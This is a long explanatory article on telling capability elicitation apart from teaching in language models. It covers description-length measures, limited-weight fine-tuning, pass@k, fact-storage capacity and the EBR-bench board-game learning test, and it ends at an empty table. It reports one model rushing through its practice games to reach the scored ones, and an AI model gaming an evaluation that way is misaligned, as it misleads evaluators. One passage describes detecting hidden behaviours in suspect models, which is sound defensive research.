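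Suppose the two models in the opening example both start with a loss of 1 bit per answer and finish at 0.1 after 1,000 answers. The model that already knew the rule stays at 1 bit for ten answers and then drops to 0.1, so Alice sends 10 × 1 + 990 × 0.1 = 109 bits. With the finished model she would have needed 1,000 × 0.1 = 100 bits, so the EDL is 9 bits. The other model's loss declines evenly from 1 to 0.1 and averages 0.55, so Alice sends 550 bits and the EDL is 450 bits. The second model absorbed fifty times as much information from the same data, although both finish with the same loss.

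A small EDL suggests elicitation because selecting a known procedure takes much less information than building one. Suppose a model can carry out eight procedures and is equally likely to use any of them on a new task. If each procedure gives a different answer to the first question, the correct answer provides the 3 bits needed to identify the right one, and the model can then answer every later question.

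A low bit count doesn't prove that the model already had the ability, because there may have been little to learn. If the answer to every question is the same newly invented code word, one example may be enough to teach it, even though no model could have known it beforehand. Donoway and colleagues therefore judge EDL relative to how much the ability improved. An evaluator also needs some idea of how much information the task contains.

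### What else changes the count

EDL depends on the training method as well as on the model. Donoway and colleagues compare two runs that differ only in the learning rate. With a rate ten times lower, the loss falls more slowly, so the model trains on more answers while its loss is still high, and its EDL goes up. If the model that knew the rule took 100 answers to improve instead of ten, its EDL would be 90 bits instead of 9, even though it knew just as much before training. Comparisons between models or tasks therefore need to use the same training procedure.

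A different problem is that learning the answer format can look like elicitation, even if the model still can't do the task. The loss may start many bits higher because the training answers begin "The answer is" and the model was predicting a bare number. The model learns the phrase from a few examples, which produces an early gain. As the previous section described, much of the older models' disadvantage on MMLU came from its multiple-choice format. Donoway and colleagues recommend counting only the loss on the answer tokens, or teaching the format separately first.

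The measure also averages over the test questions. If a rule saves 1 bit on only 1% of the questions, learning it lowers the average loss by 0.01 bits. An evaluator worried about a rare but dangerous skill would have to measure it on a test set made up of questions that require it.

EDL measures absorbed information, but it can be negative. Donoway and colleagues prove that it is non-negative on average if the training and test examples are independent draws from the same distribution and no training step increases, on average, the loss on new examples. Too high a learning rate can break the second condition, and so can training for so long that the model memorises its examples. For instance, a model might have a loss of 1 bit per answer throughout its first pass over 1,000 answers, then memorise them and have its loss on new questions rise to 1.3 bits. Its EDL would be 1,000 − 1,300 = −300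 bits, meaning that training had made its predictions worse. A single run can also give a slightly negative EDL by chance, because the test set is finite.

Finally, the analysis covers only training on worked answers. Donoway and colleagues leave reinforcement learning to future work.

### How the count grows with the data

A single EDL value is hard to interpret without knowing how large the task is, so Donoway and colleagues also look at how EDL per example changes as the training dataset grows. If the model already has the ability, EDL per example falls from the start. The model that knew the rule absorbs about 9 bits from either 100 or 1,000 examples, so its average falls from 0.09 to 0.009 bits per example.

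If the model has to learn many separate pieces, the average first rises. Donoway and colleagues show this with a simplified task made of *K* concepts that come up equally often. The model learns a concept from one example, which lowers its loss on that concept by Δ bits. Training on *n* examples then gives an expected average of

$$\frac{\mathrm{EDL}}{n} = \Delta\cdot\frac{1-e^{-r}-r\,e^{-r}}{r}$$

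where *r* = *n*/*K* is the number of examples per concept. With 100 concepts and Δ = 1, this is about 0.05 bits per example for 10 examples, 0.30 for 179 and 0.10 for 1,000. After 10 examples the model still fails on most of the test, so the finished model predicts hardly better than the untrained one and the difference between them is small. The average peaks at about 1.79 examples per concept. After that, most new examples repeat something the model has already learned.

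Donoway and colleagues summarise experiments that look for these patterns in Llama 3 models (1 to 8 billion weights), Qwen2.5 models (1.5 to 14 billion) and TinyStories-1B, using arithmetic and reasoning tasks. As the amount of data increased, EDL per token fell steadily in the cases they classed as elicitation and rose at first in those they classed as teaching. When they shuffled the answers so that there was nothing to learn, EDL dropped to nearly zero.

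The experimenters also varied what a model knew before training on the target task. After they taught it a related skill, such as multiplication written with an operator sign, it needed about 10 to 100 times less information for the target task, and the pattern changed from that of teaching to that of elicitation. This is better evidence than the curves alone because the experimenters knew what they had added. With an ordinary pretrained model, an evaluator has to infer prior knowledge from the curve.

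*Bits That Count*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, applies the same measure to arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning. In many cases, eliciting an ability took only a few bits from a single example to reach a large fraction of the model's best performance. Teaching a model to a comparable level took orders of magnitude more information. The paper's controlled experiments link these patterns to whether the model had relevant knowledge before training.

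### Training only a few weights

Another way to limit what training can add is to limit the number of weights it may change. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, from the NeurIPS conference in 2025, does this by picking weights at random, training only those and leaving the rest as they were. It compares the result with full fine-tuning:

$$\text{share of gap recovered} = \frac{s_m - s_0}{s_{\mathrm{full}} - s_0}$$

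Here *s*₀ is the score before fine-tuning, *s*_m the score after training *m* weights, and *s*_full the score after training all of them. Training 10 to 100 weights recovered up to half of the gap between *s*₀ and *s*_full, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. The relationship between *m* and the share recovered followed a logistic (S-shaped) curve across tasks and model families, including reasoning models.

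At the common precision of 32 bits each, 100 weights can store at most 3,200 bits, about as much as 400 characters of plain text. The weights were chosen at random, so their positions carry no information about the task. A change this small seems unlikely to contain the grammar of a language or a large set of facts, so most of what the model needed for the recovered half must already have been in the other weights.

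But half of the performance gap isn't necessarily half of the ability. An instruction such as "reply with one letter" easily fits into 3,200 bits. If badly formatted answers caused half of the original gap, correcting the format would recover that half. The study presents the method only as a potential way to separate elicitation from teaching.

Some behaviours may also be easy to teach to any model with a small change. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) adds controls for this to a method for finding hidden behaviours. The method trains a random fraction of a model's weights for 100 steps and measures the behaviour every ten steps. It divides each score by the same model's score at that step when all its weights are trained. It then repeats the test on unrelated behaviours and on control models of similar size that are believed not to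 have the hidden behaviour. If the suspect model recovers far more of the behaviour than the control models do with the same fraction of weights, the most likely explanation is that it was already closer to having the behaviour before this training.

### What the model could reach before training

Evaluators can also look for the ability before training the model. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (Li and Liu, 2026) calls the set of behaviours that a model can practically produce its *accessible support*. Training that makes these behaviours more reliable is "elicitation", and training that adds new ones is "creation".

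The word "practically" is essential. A language model gives almost every sequence of tokens some probability, however tiny, so in a strict sense nearly every correct answer is possible from the start. Li and Liu therefore define access relative to a budget, such as a number of attempts or an amount of search. They distinguish four situations:

| Situation | Behaviour before training | What can improve it |
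|---|---|---|
| Covered by demonstrations | The model already produces it in ordinary use | Examples or rewards make it more consistent |
| In the tail | It is rare in one attempt but turns up over many | Training rewards or copies the rare successes |
| Behind a barrier | It requires a series of unlikely intermediate steps | Search, tools or rewards for partial progress |
| Unsupported | The model doesn't produce it at all | New data, more pretraining or a different architecture |

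The first two correspond to an elicitation failure. An unsupported behaviour may reflect an acquisition limit, if new data would be enough, or a structural limit, if the architecture has to change. Behaviour behind a barrier is harder to classify. The model may be able to take every step separately but almost never complete the whole sequence, and a search procedure can get it to do so. Li and Liu would call this creation, but it isn't teaching in the sense of adding task information from outside.

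Their paper argues for a way of classifying results and reports no experiments. They also say that accessible support has no single correct estimator. The paper is still useful because it explains how a large jump in the score can come from a behaviour the model already had before the training.

Reinforcement learning usually includes a penalty for moving too far from the model's original behaviour. If β is the strength of the penalty, the best possible result for two answers *a* and *b* satisfies

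$$\ln\frac{q(a)}{q(b)} = \ln\frac{p_0(a)}{p_0(b)} + \frac{R(a)-R(b)}{\beta}$$

where *p*₀ and *q* are the probabilities before and after training and *R* is the reward. Suppose a model gives the correct answer once in 1,000 attempts and otherwise gives the same wrong one. The correct answer earns a reward of 1 and the wrong one earns 0. At β = 0.5, training raises the chance of a correct answer only to about 0.7%. It reaches 13% at β = 0.2 and 96% at β = 0.1. In the last case a user would see a model that had gone from almost complete failure to almost complete success, but training would only have made an existing answer more frequent.

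### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

To find such rare successes, researchers let the model try each problem many times. *Pass@k* is the probability that at least one of *k* attempts is correct. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, then

$$\mathrm{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

and the score on a benchmark is the average over its problems. With *p* = 0.001, pass@1 is 0.1%, pass@100 is 9.5% and pass@1,000 is 63%. In practice *p* is unknown, so researchers generate *n* answers to a problem, count the *c* correct ones and calculate how often a random selection of *k* answers would include at least one of them:

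$$\widehat{\mathrm{pass@}k} = 1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

Pass@1 measures how reliably a model solves problems, while pass@k for large *k* estimates how many it can solve at all. Training can move the two in opposite directions. Suppose a benchmark has 100 problems, and the original model solves each in 5% of attempts. Its pass@1 is 5%, and its pass@256 is almost 100%. After reinforcement learning, it solves 60 of the problems in 90% of attempts and never solves the other 40. Pass@1 has risen to 54%, but pass@256 has fallen to 60%. The trained model is much more useful to someone who wants one good answer, even though it can solve fewer of the problems.

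Yue and colleagues reported this kind of pattern in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025). Their trained models did better when *k* was small, but the original models overtook them as *k* grew. The researchers concluded that current training mostly made the models better at finding solutions already within their reach. Nvidia researchers disputed this in *ProRL* (2025). They trained a model for much longer and on more varied tasks, and reported gains on some problems that the original model failed no matter how many attempts it had.

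Yuan and colleagues, in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025), invented operations on strings of text so that they would not have to guess what pretraining had included. They first taught a model the individual operations, then used reinforcement learning to reward it for combining them. The model learned to handle new combinations, including longer ones than it had practised.

Whether that counts as a new ability depends partly on whether we count steps or whole tasks. Suppose a task has ten steps and the model gets each one right 10% of the time. It can do every step, but it completes all ten only once in ten billion attempts, so pass@1,000 is practically zero. If training raises the success rate of each step to 90%, the model completes the task 35% of the time. Training has made ten existing abilities more reliable if we count steps, but has added a new one if we count finished tasks.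 This case fits Li and Liu's barrier category, under which training counts as having created the ability.

They consider the objection that reinforcement learning can discover things, because checking an answer is often easier than writing a good demonstration. They accept this, but credit the whole system, including the search or tools that produced the successful attempts, because reward alone has nothing to reinforce if no attempt succeeds. They also warn against comparing reinforcement learning with fine-tuning on ordinary human answers, since the reward gives one model information about rare successes that the other never receives. Fine-tuning on the model's own successful attempts, selected by the same checker, would be a fairer comparison.

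Pass@k is an imperfect measure of what a model can reach. On a multiple-choice question with four options, random guessing gives a pass@16 of 99%, so a high value is weak evidence of ability unless guessing is unlikely to succeed or someone checks the reasoning. A value of zero doesn't prove that the model can't solve the problem. If it fails 1,000 independent attempts, its success rate is probably below 0.3%, but it could still succeed within the next 10,000. Anyone who claims that training created an ability should therefore report how many attempts the original model had.

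### Which failures did training repair?

If training mainly brings out abilities a model already has, it should fix more failures in models that have most of the necessary skills. Xing, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Primitive*, tested something close to this on 182 mathematics problems from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very difficult academic questions. For each problem, they wrote down the "primitive", the central idea that makes it solvable, such as a hidden symmetry or a quantity that never changes. They then checked whether a model could find this idea from the problem alone, and whether it could solve the problem once given the idea.

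Giving models the idea raised the scores of all 12 that Xing and colleagues tested, by 18 to 30 percentage points. GPT-5.4, the strongest, rose from 67% to 87%. Part of the gain came from information the models didn't have, because the ideas were written using the full solution. So Xing and colleagues also tested ideas that GPT-5.4 produced from the problem alone. These raised the score of Qwen3.6-27B, a smaller model that started at 53%, by 12 points, compared with 26 for the ideas based on the solutions. A step-by-step plan from GPT-5.4 added only 3 points, and Qwen's own attempt at stating the idea lowered its score by 12. Qwen could evidently use a good idea much more often than it could find one.

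Xing and colleagues then trained three Qwen3.5 models, with 4, 9 and 27 billion weights, on 709 problems from doctoral qualifying exams. One method was ordinary fine-tuning on proofs written by people. In the other, self-distillation, the model wrote its own solutions, and a copy of it that was given the reference proof corrected its token probabilities. Before training, the three models had failed 341 times in total. The table shows how many of these failures became correct answers.

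| Before training, the model could | Failures | Repaired by fine-tuning | Repaired by self-distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the idea but not find it | 147 | 20.4% | 21.1% |
| Neither find nor use it | 147 | 6.8% | 8.2% |
| Find the idea but not use it | 27 | 11.1% | 0.0% |
| Both find and use it | 20 | 35.0% | 30.0% |

Fine-tuning repaired 30 failures by models that could use the missing idea, but only 10 by models that could not. The first group had more repairs at all three model sizes. This fits the view that a failure is easier to repair when the model already has part of the ability. It doesn't establish that training brought out an existing ability, because the training proofs could have taught the models some of the missing ideas.

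Chance may also explain a good part of the difference. A model that solves a problem in one attempt out of five will usually fail the first time, but it still has a 20% chance of passing a second attempt without training. Problems that a model can solve with a hint are probably also the ones it sometimes solves without one, so simply rerunning the model would appear to "repair" more of those failures. The failures by models that could both find and use the idea are the most likely to have been bad luck, and fine-tuning repaired those most often, though there were only 20 of them.

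After fine-tuning, the 9-billion-weight model also failed some problems it had solved before, and its total fell from 70 to 59 of the 182 problems. Xing and colleagues attribute such losses to drift, meaning that training disturbed reasoning that had worked before. But they trained each model with a single random seed and did not report a rerun of the original models, so some of the gains and losses may be noise. Running the original model many times on every problem would show how often failures disappear without training, and only repairs above that rate could count as an effect of the training.

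## How many times must a model see a fact, and when does its storage run out?

A model can't work out a stranger's birth date from general principles, so without documents to consult, it can give the date reliably only if it stored it in its weights during training. This makes factual recall convenient for comparing acquisition limits with structural ones. Researchers can invent people who appear nowhere else, control how often each one appears in the training text, and test how many details the model recalls. If the model fails after 10 exposures and succeeds after 1,000, the failure was an acquisition limit. If the weights have no room left, the model can learn one fact only by losing another, and the number of weights is a structural limit.

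### How a fact enters the weights

Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, followed this process one training step at a time. They took partly trained OLMo checkpoints with 1 and 7 billion weights and resumed pretraining with passages about invented subjects, such as a government of Mars. Some passages appeared ten times in identical wording, 100 steps apart. Others appeared ten times in different paraphrases, or only once. At each step the researchers measured the probability the model gave to a key phrase about the subject.

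The probability jumped shortly after each exposure and then declined as the model trained on other text. When the next exposure came soon enough, it added to what was left of the last gain. The jumps were larger in the 7-billion-weight model than in the smaller one, but they were no larger after 1.5 trillion tokens of pretraining than after 170 billion.

To describe the forgetting, Chang and colleagues measured *R*(*t*), the share of the gain in log probability that remains *t* steps after its last peak. It fell in a nearly straight line against the logarithm of time:

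$$R(t_2)-R(t_1)\approx -a\,\log\frac{t_2}{t_1}$$

The model therefore loses the same share of the gain each time the elapsed time doubles. Because *R* is based on the logarithm of the probability, the probability itself falls roughly as a power of time. In the checkpoint trained on 500 billion tokens, the constant *a* for verbatim recall was 0.25 after identical repetitions and 0.21 after paraphrases. Identical repetitions produced bigger jumps, but the model also forgot faster after them, so most of that advantage was gone by the end of the experiment.

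If the line continues, *R* eventually reaches zero at some interval between exposures. If a fact recurred at longer intervals than that, the model would lose what it gained from each exposure before the next one and would never learn the fact. Chang and colleagues call this interval the *learnability threshold* and suggest that it explains why models learn so few obscure facts. The threshold is an extrapolation, and they expect it to vary between types of fact. If they are right, longer training on the same mixture of text may not help with a rare fact, because the exposures stay as far apart as before. The developer would have to add relevant text, as with GPT-2's errors in grammar.

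Lu and Zhang (2026), in *What the Loss Curve Misses*, measured how many times a small model must see a fact in web text to learn it. They inserted biographies of 20,000 invented people, each appearing between 1 and 256 times, and trained models with about 42 million weights. The models rarely learned facts that appeared eight times or fewer, and recall climbed from 20% to 80% between about 10 and 100 exposures. The models probably didn't miss facts for lack of room. At roughly 50 bits per person, the biographies contain about a million bits. That is a small fraction of what the experiments below found such a model can hold, although the web text also takes up space.

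The number of exposures needed also depends on the training method. When Lu and Zhang simulated training with 4-bit arithmetic, which uses fewer computing resources than the usual 16-bit kind, the models needed about 1.5 times as many exposures to reach the same recall. Their average loss on web text was only 2% worse, a difference that would hardly be noticeable on a loss curve. In *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026), models with 360 million weights improved quickly on multiple-choice questions about invented facts up to about 300 exposures and levelled off at around 1,000.

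### How much the weights can hold

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, looked for the point at which a model can store no more facts. They trained models of 1 to 500 million weights only on biographies of invented people. Each biography gives a birth date, birth city, university, subject of study, employer and place of work. The university is one of 300, all equally likely, so identifying it takes log₂ 300, or 8.2 bits. All the details of one person, including pronoun, come to 47.6 bits.

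A model has stored a bit, in this sense, when training has removed a bit of uncertainty about these details. Leaving aside a similar term for the names, the total for *N* people is

$$\text{stored bits} = N\,(47.6-\ell)$$

where ℓ is the model's remaining loss per person, in bits, on the words that carry the facts. Stock phrases such as "was born on" do not count. Allen-Zhu and Li prove that the weights must contain at least about this much information to reach the measured loss.

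After 1,000 exposures to each person, the best models stored about 2 bits per weight (or "per parameter"), and none stored more than 2.3. After 100 exposures, the best stored about 1 bit per weight. The number and width of the layers had little effect on these figures. Rounding the trained weights to 8 bits barely reduced capacity, but rounding them to 4 bits cut it to 0.7 bits per weight, so compressing a trained model can also remove facts.

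In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models on random sequences instead of language. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token carries 11 bits, so a sequence carries 704, and because the tokens are random, there is no pattern that could shorten the description. They calculated how much a model had stored by taking the total bits in its training sequences and subtracting the bits still needed to reconstruct those sequences with the model's help. As they added sequences, the number of stored bits rose and then levelled off, at an average of 3.51 bits per weight for models trained in 16-bit precision. Training in 32-bit precision raised this average only to 3.83.

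Both groups count a reduction in uncertainty, so the definition of a bit can't explain much of the gap between 2 and 3.5. The gap probably owes more to what they leave out of the count. Allen-Zhu and Li's models also had to learn English sentences, which weren't counted, while Morris and colleagues counted every token of their random sequences. The amount of training also differed greatly. Morris and colleagues trained for a million steps with 2,048 sequences in each. With a dataset of 36,000 sequences, about what their 6.9-million-weight model could hold, the model saw each sequence about 57,000 times. With 8 million sequences, each was seen only about 256 times, and one model stored 2.0 million bits, compared with about 3.6 million on smaller datasets. Neither group ran an experiment that separates these causes.

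### A billion-parameter example

Suppose a model has a billion weights and each record contains 50 bits, about as much as one of the biographies. At 1 bit per weight, the model can hold a billion bits, or 20 million records, and at 2 bits per weight it can hold 40 million. This estimate extends Allen-Zhu and Li's results to a model twice as large as any they trained, and it assumes that the training text contains only these records.

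They also tested what happens when it does. In one experiment, seven-eighths of the training tokens came from biographies of 100 million other people, each of whom appeared too rarely for the model to learn about them. The table applies the results to the example.

| Exposures per record | Other text | Bits per weight | Records stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | None | 1 | 20 million |
| 1,000 | None | 2 | 40 million |
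| 100 | Seven-eighths rare biographies | 0.05 | 1 million |
| 1,000 | Seven-eighths rare biographies | 0.8 | 15 million |

The damage depends on what the other text contains. When that text was a thousand biographies repeated over and over, the model learned the useful records as well as before. Putting a special marker in front of every useful record also helped, reducing the loss at 100 exposures from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2.

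Now suppose the developer trains the model only on 30 million records, or 1.5 billion bits, and wants it to know them all. After 100 exposures to each record, the model has stored at most a billion bits, so at least a third of the information is missing. More repetition should supply it, because Allen-Zhu and Li found that models recalled almost everything after 1,000 exposures when the data came to no more than 1.8 bits per weight. The missing facts therefore reflect an acquisition limit. With 60 million records, or 3 billion bits, about a third of the information would still be missing after 1,000 exposures. At 1.8 bits per weight, the developer would need a model with about 1.7 billion weights. Alternatively, the developer could leave the records in a database for the model to look up, which takes no room in the weights. The model may also be missing parts of records, such as when it knows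 everyone's employer but is unsure of their birth dates.

A ceiling of 2 bits per weight depends on how the developer trains the model. The only limit that applies to every training method is the number of bits in the weights. A billion 16-bit weights contain 16 billion bits, enough for 320 million records. If a model stops at 40 million records, more repetition of the same kind may not help, but a better training method might, in which case the shortfall is partly an optimisation failure.

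In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier experiments stopped too soon. They looked for the narrowest single-layer transformer that could memorise a set of random facts perfectly, allowing up to 40,000 exposures per fact and searching automatically for the best training settings. Across sets of 45 to 49,920 facts, the necessary width grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts. But the models were tiny, and the weight count leaves out the embedding table, which has a separate row of numbers for each entity and so grows with the dataset. The result supports longer training and better tuning, though it doesn't show that a model with a fixed total number of weights can hold exponentially more facts.

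### Estimating exposure in real models

Nobody controlled how often each fact appeared in the training text of a commercial model. Evaluators have to estimate it from the corpus, if they can get one. Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025), in *From Data to Knowledge*, trained eight models on Wikipedia, with 172 to 432 million weights, and counted the sentences that mention both parts of a fact, such as an aircraft and its manufacturer. On multiple-choice questions, the models scored 26 to 33% on facts with fewer than 1,024 such sentences and 79 to 89% on the others. The researchers then fitted a curve for the chance of a correct answer after *x* occurrences:

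$$F(x) = 1-\frac{0.88}{(1+x)^{\alpha}}$$

For the model that learned most efficiently, α was 0.12. The curve gives it a 12% chance of answering correctly with no occurrences, when it can only make an educated guess, then 34% after 10, 49% after 100 and 62% after 1,000. The model's actual score on facts with at least 1,024 matches was 85%, so the curve seems to describe rare facts better than common ones. The curve also has no threshold count at which a model suddenly learns a fact.

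These counts can be too high or too low. A sentence can mention Boeing and the 747 without saying who built the aircraft, or state the fact using "it" instead of the name. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* suggests that overcounting may be one reason facts in natural text appear to need more exposures than invented ones. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) counts exact copies of a sentence with infini-gram, a searchable index of training corpora. The result is a minimum, because the search misses copies with different punctuation and the index omits the last stage of OLMo-2's pretraining. A failed search looks like a count of zero, so every batch of searches begins with a sentence known to be in the corpus.

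If the developer keeps the corpus secret, evaluators may substitute an open one, as *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) does with Dolma, a public collection of text. This gives only a rough idea of what the model encountered. Even a good count of how often a fact occurs predicts little about whether the model will know it. When *LMEnt* (2025) tested a model with a billion weights at intervals during pretraining, the model forgot some facts that occurred over 1,000 times and learned some that occurred ten times or fewer.

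*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026), a study from the company Pine AI, tests the effect of model size without counting how often each model saw a fact. Li asked 93 openly released models, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion weights, up to 1,400 questions about increasingly obscure facts. Accuracy rose in proportion to the logarithm of model size, which explained 91% of the variation. Newer models did no better than older ones of the same size, despite years of improvement in training.

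That is what we would expect if the number of weights limits how many facts a model knows, but it doesn't prove that the weights are full. Chang and colleagues found that larger models also gain more from each exposure, so they could know more rare facts even if their weights aren't full. Li also dropped any question that a stronger reference model got wrong and a weaker one got right, which builds some of the relationship with size into the test.

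### Stored facts that the model fails to recall

A wrong answer doesn't always mean that the fact is missing from the weights. When Allen-Zhu and Li repeated each biography 1,000 times in identical wording, the models stored almost 2 bits per weight but could answer almost no questions about the people, even after fine-tuning on questions about others. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) reports a milder version of this problem in models with 4 and 8 billion weights. Those trained on repeated statements often gave approximately correct answers that failed strict marking, and varied examples of the same facts made the knowledge easier to use. Researchers who report how many times a model saw a fact therefore also need to report whether the wording changed.

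Recall may be the main difficulty for the strongest models. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) tested 13 models on facts from Wikipedia and found that the best had encoded over 95% of them. When these models failed, it was mostly because they couldn't recall a fact they had encoded, especially if the fact was rare or the question reversed the order in which it is usually stated. Wikipedia covers fairly prominent subjects, so the share encoded may be much lower for obscure ones. Large models plausibly have room for this material, since Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that 7 billion weights could hold more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks.

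Multiple-choice questions may bring out facts that seem to be missing, and so may prompts with more of the original context. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) found that longer prompts made models reproduce more of their training text. If neither works, an evaluator can train the model further on the missing facts, worded in varied ways, together with a set of facts it already knows. If the model learns the new facts and keeps the old ones, it had an acquisition limit. If it keeps losing old facts as it gains new ones, even though training repeats both sets, the weights may be full.

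## Do models improve when they repeat a task after training has ended?

Most users of a language model never change its weights. They give it instructions and information, and let it try again if it fails. A model that got better with each attempt could learn a job while doing it, but it could also pick up dangerous abilities after its developer had finished testing it. Evaluators look for this kind of learning by freezing the weights, having the model repeat a task and plotting its score against the number of attempts.

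### How experience carries over

When its weights are frozen, a model can carry a lesson from one attempt to the next only through the context window or through notes it saves in files and reads later. If the window is filling up, the harness may use *compaction*, which replaces older text with a shorter version, usually a summary.

Suppose a model plays a card game that takes 600,000 tokens, and the harness compacts the context whenever it reaches 250,000. Compaction will happen about twice before the first game ends. The model loses that game because it ignored a wolf. A summary that records only "lost on day two" won't help it in the fifth game. To improve its score, the model has to work out that ignoring the wolf caused the loss, write that down, keep the note intact while editing others, and deal with the next wolf it meets. If any of these steps fails, the score may not rise.

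A flat curve is therefore evidence about practice with that harness for that many attempts, but only weak evidence about fine-tuning, which needs neither notes nor summaries. A model that plays no better in its thirtieth game than in its first might still improve quickly if someone trained it on a thousand expert games. A rising curve is more informative because it shows that the existing weights can produce better play once the right information is in the input, so the early failures didn't reflect a structural limit for this kind of practice.

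### Thirty games of Earthborne Rangers

Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, built EBR-bench to test whether models improve when they repeat a task. Models play Earthborne Rangers, a board game in which the player explores a wilderness and completes objectives. Few models are likely to have memorised such an obscure game, and it consists almost entirely of cards, so poor vision can't explain a low score. The benchmark covers the first five days of the game's story, which include 21 objectives and take an experienced human two to four hours. Models get the rulebook, a card database and a map.

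Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026) reported the first results. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro played the game up to 30 times in a row. They were told that only the last fifth of the games would count and were encouraged to take notes. Their scores stayed roughly flat, far below the 20 objectives that one experienced human player had completed. Newer models did somewhat better than those from a year earlier, but the difference was already present in their first games.

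Many of the missed objectives were due to "fatigue", the game's version of damage. Fatigue moves cards from the player's deck to a separate pile, and the day ends when the deck runs out. An expert takes about 0.6 fatigue per round and gets about 15 rounds in a day, while a random player takes 3.5 per round and gets about 5 rounds. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 both took 2.1 per round and got fewer than 8 rounds a day. They often pursued objectives without first neutralising whatever was harming them. One would expect practice to correct this mistake, because the player takes fatigue from it in nearly every round.

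The models also varied their strategies little in practice, so they had little chance to find out whether another strategy worked better. Before each game the player builds a 24-card deck, and the strongest deck might allow twice the score of the weakest. Even a coarse classification has 32 types of deck, but each model used a single type in at least half of its practice games, and one model used the same type in all of them. Opus 4.8 tried only a quarter to a fifth as many decks as the two older models that tried the most. Gemini 3.1 Pro ended its last few practice games as fast as it could, to get to the games that counted.

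To see whether the models could use lessons they had failed to work out, Epoch AI gave them a strategy guide containing all the advice an experienced player could think of. Their scores rose by only 2 to 3.5 objectives out of 21, depending on the model. This suggests that they had trouble applying advice as well as discovering it, but the gain also depends on the guide. A later guide from Epoch AI, with a recommended deck and explicit steps to follow, had a larger effect.

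Epoch AI concluded that models are still fairly limited by what their training covered, and thought that focused training could plausibly improve their play. The experiments included no fine-tuning, so they can't confirm this. Newer models have improved quickly at Slay the Spire, a better-known card game. *AI systems are improving rapidly at Slay the Spire and its sequel* (Ou and Chen, 2026) reports that by October 2026 leading models won over 90% of games at the easiest setting and up to 20% at the hardest, though a few months earlier they could barely beat the game. Those gains came from new model releases, so they don't show that any single model improved through practice.

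### The learning score

The July results came from only one to three runs per model, so Epoch AI soon redesigned the test. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* describes the current method. A standard run consists of eight practice games and two scored games, and the better of the two scored games gives the run's result. The *learning score* compares this with a run that has no practice:

$$\text{learning score} = \mathbb{E}\big[\max(g_9, g_{10})\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\max(h_1, h_2)\big]$$

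Here *g*₉ and *g*₁₀ are the numbers of objectives completed in the last two games of a ten-game run. The numbers *h*₁ and *h*₂ come from a separate run of only two games, in which the model is told that it has to score as high as possible right away. 𝔼 is the average over repeated runs.

Suppose a model completes 4 and 6 objectives in the two-game run, and 9 and 7 in the last two games of the ten-game run. The better scores are 6 and 9, so the gain is 3 objectives. If it completed 12 objectives in its fifth game, that wouldn't count, because it failed to repeat the success when asked. Taking the better of two games adds some luck to both sides of the comparison, so most of it cancels out. The separate two-game run is needed because a model may spend its practice games exploring, which would lower its early scores. Comparing those scores with the final ones would exaggerate the gain.

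In late July the models' learning scores were negative or indistinguishable from zero, which Epoch AI attributes to poor notes. Epoch AI has also seen more capable models write better notes. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 gained 5 objectives from practice in one experimental setting and other leading models gained 2 to 3, so the title of the July report no longer describes the strongest models.

The smaller gains may be due to chance. If the result varies between runs with a standard deviation of 3 objectives, and each average comes from five runs, the standard error of the difference is √(9/5 + 9/5), or about 1.9 objectives. Random variation could then easily produce a learning score of 2, but would be much less likely to produce a score of 5.

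Epoch AI also tested how people learn the game. It recruited 15 people from the personal and professional networks of the benchmark's creators and paid them $30 an hour plus bonuses for high scores. Some already knew the game. They played up to ten games through a text interface built on the same game engine the models used. Two dropped out early, and the best of the other 13 completed all 21 objectives. People can't forget their practice, so Epoch AI compared their scored games with their first two games. This may exaggerate human learning because the participants knew that their early games wouldn't count, although Epoch AI saw no sign that anyone played them without trying. Since the release of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, leading models have scored above the median human on average and have occasionally matched the best.

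### An audit, a compaction setting and a powerful card

Generality Labs, an auditing organisation under contract to Epoch AI, reviewed the first version of the benchmark. It praised the game tasks but concluded that the benchmark, as a test of continual learning, "frustrates and weakens itself through under-eliciting". Models let their notes fill up with anecdotes and left contradictions uncorrected. The auditors suggested using many more games, making models reorganise their notes, warning them before each compaction, applying one compaction method to all models, and adding comparison runs without notes or compaction.

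Epoch AI partly followed the last suggestion with its two-game run, which involves much less compaction and note-taking than a ten-game run. It also tried 18-game runs but dropped them because the extra games had little effect on the results. It chose not to force models to tidy their notes or to warn them about compaction, because it considers managing notes and coping with compaction part of the ability it wants to measure. It let each model keep its provider's compaction method because people are likely to use the model that way.

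Epoch AI concedes that the benchmark probably doesn't measure the most that models could learn. The benchmark's design makes sense for predicting how a model will perform with little help, but it is less suitable for finding out what a determined user could get from the model. If a model fails because its notes are disorganized, the problem may be one of elicitation, which a better harness would fix.

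Even the timing of compaction affects models' scores. Epoch AI ran five models twice, once with compaction at 250,000 tokens and once at about 90% of the context window. The table shows how much the earlier compaction changed their scores.

| Model | Change in percentage points | Change in objectives, out of 21 |
|---|---|---|
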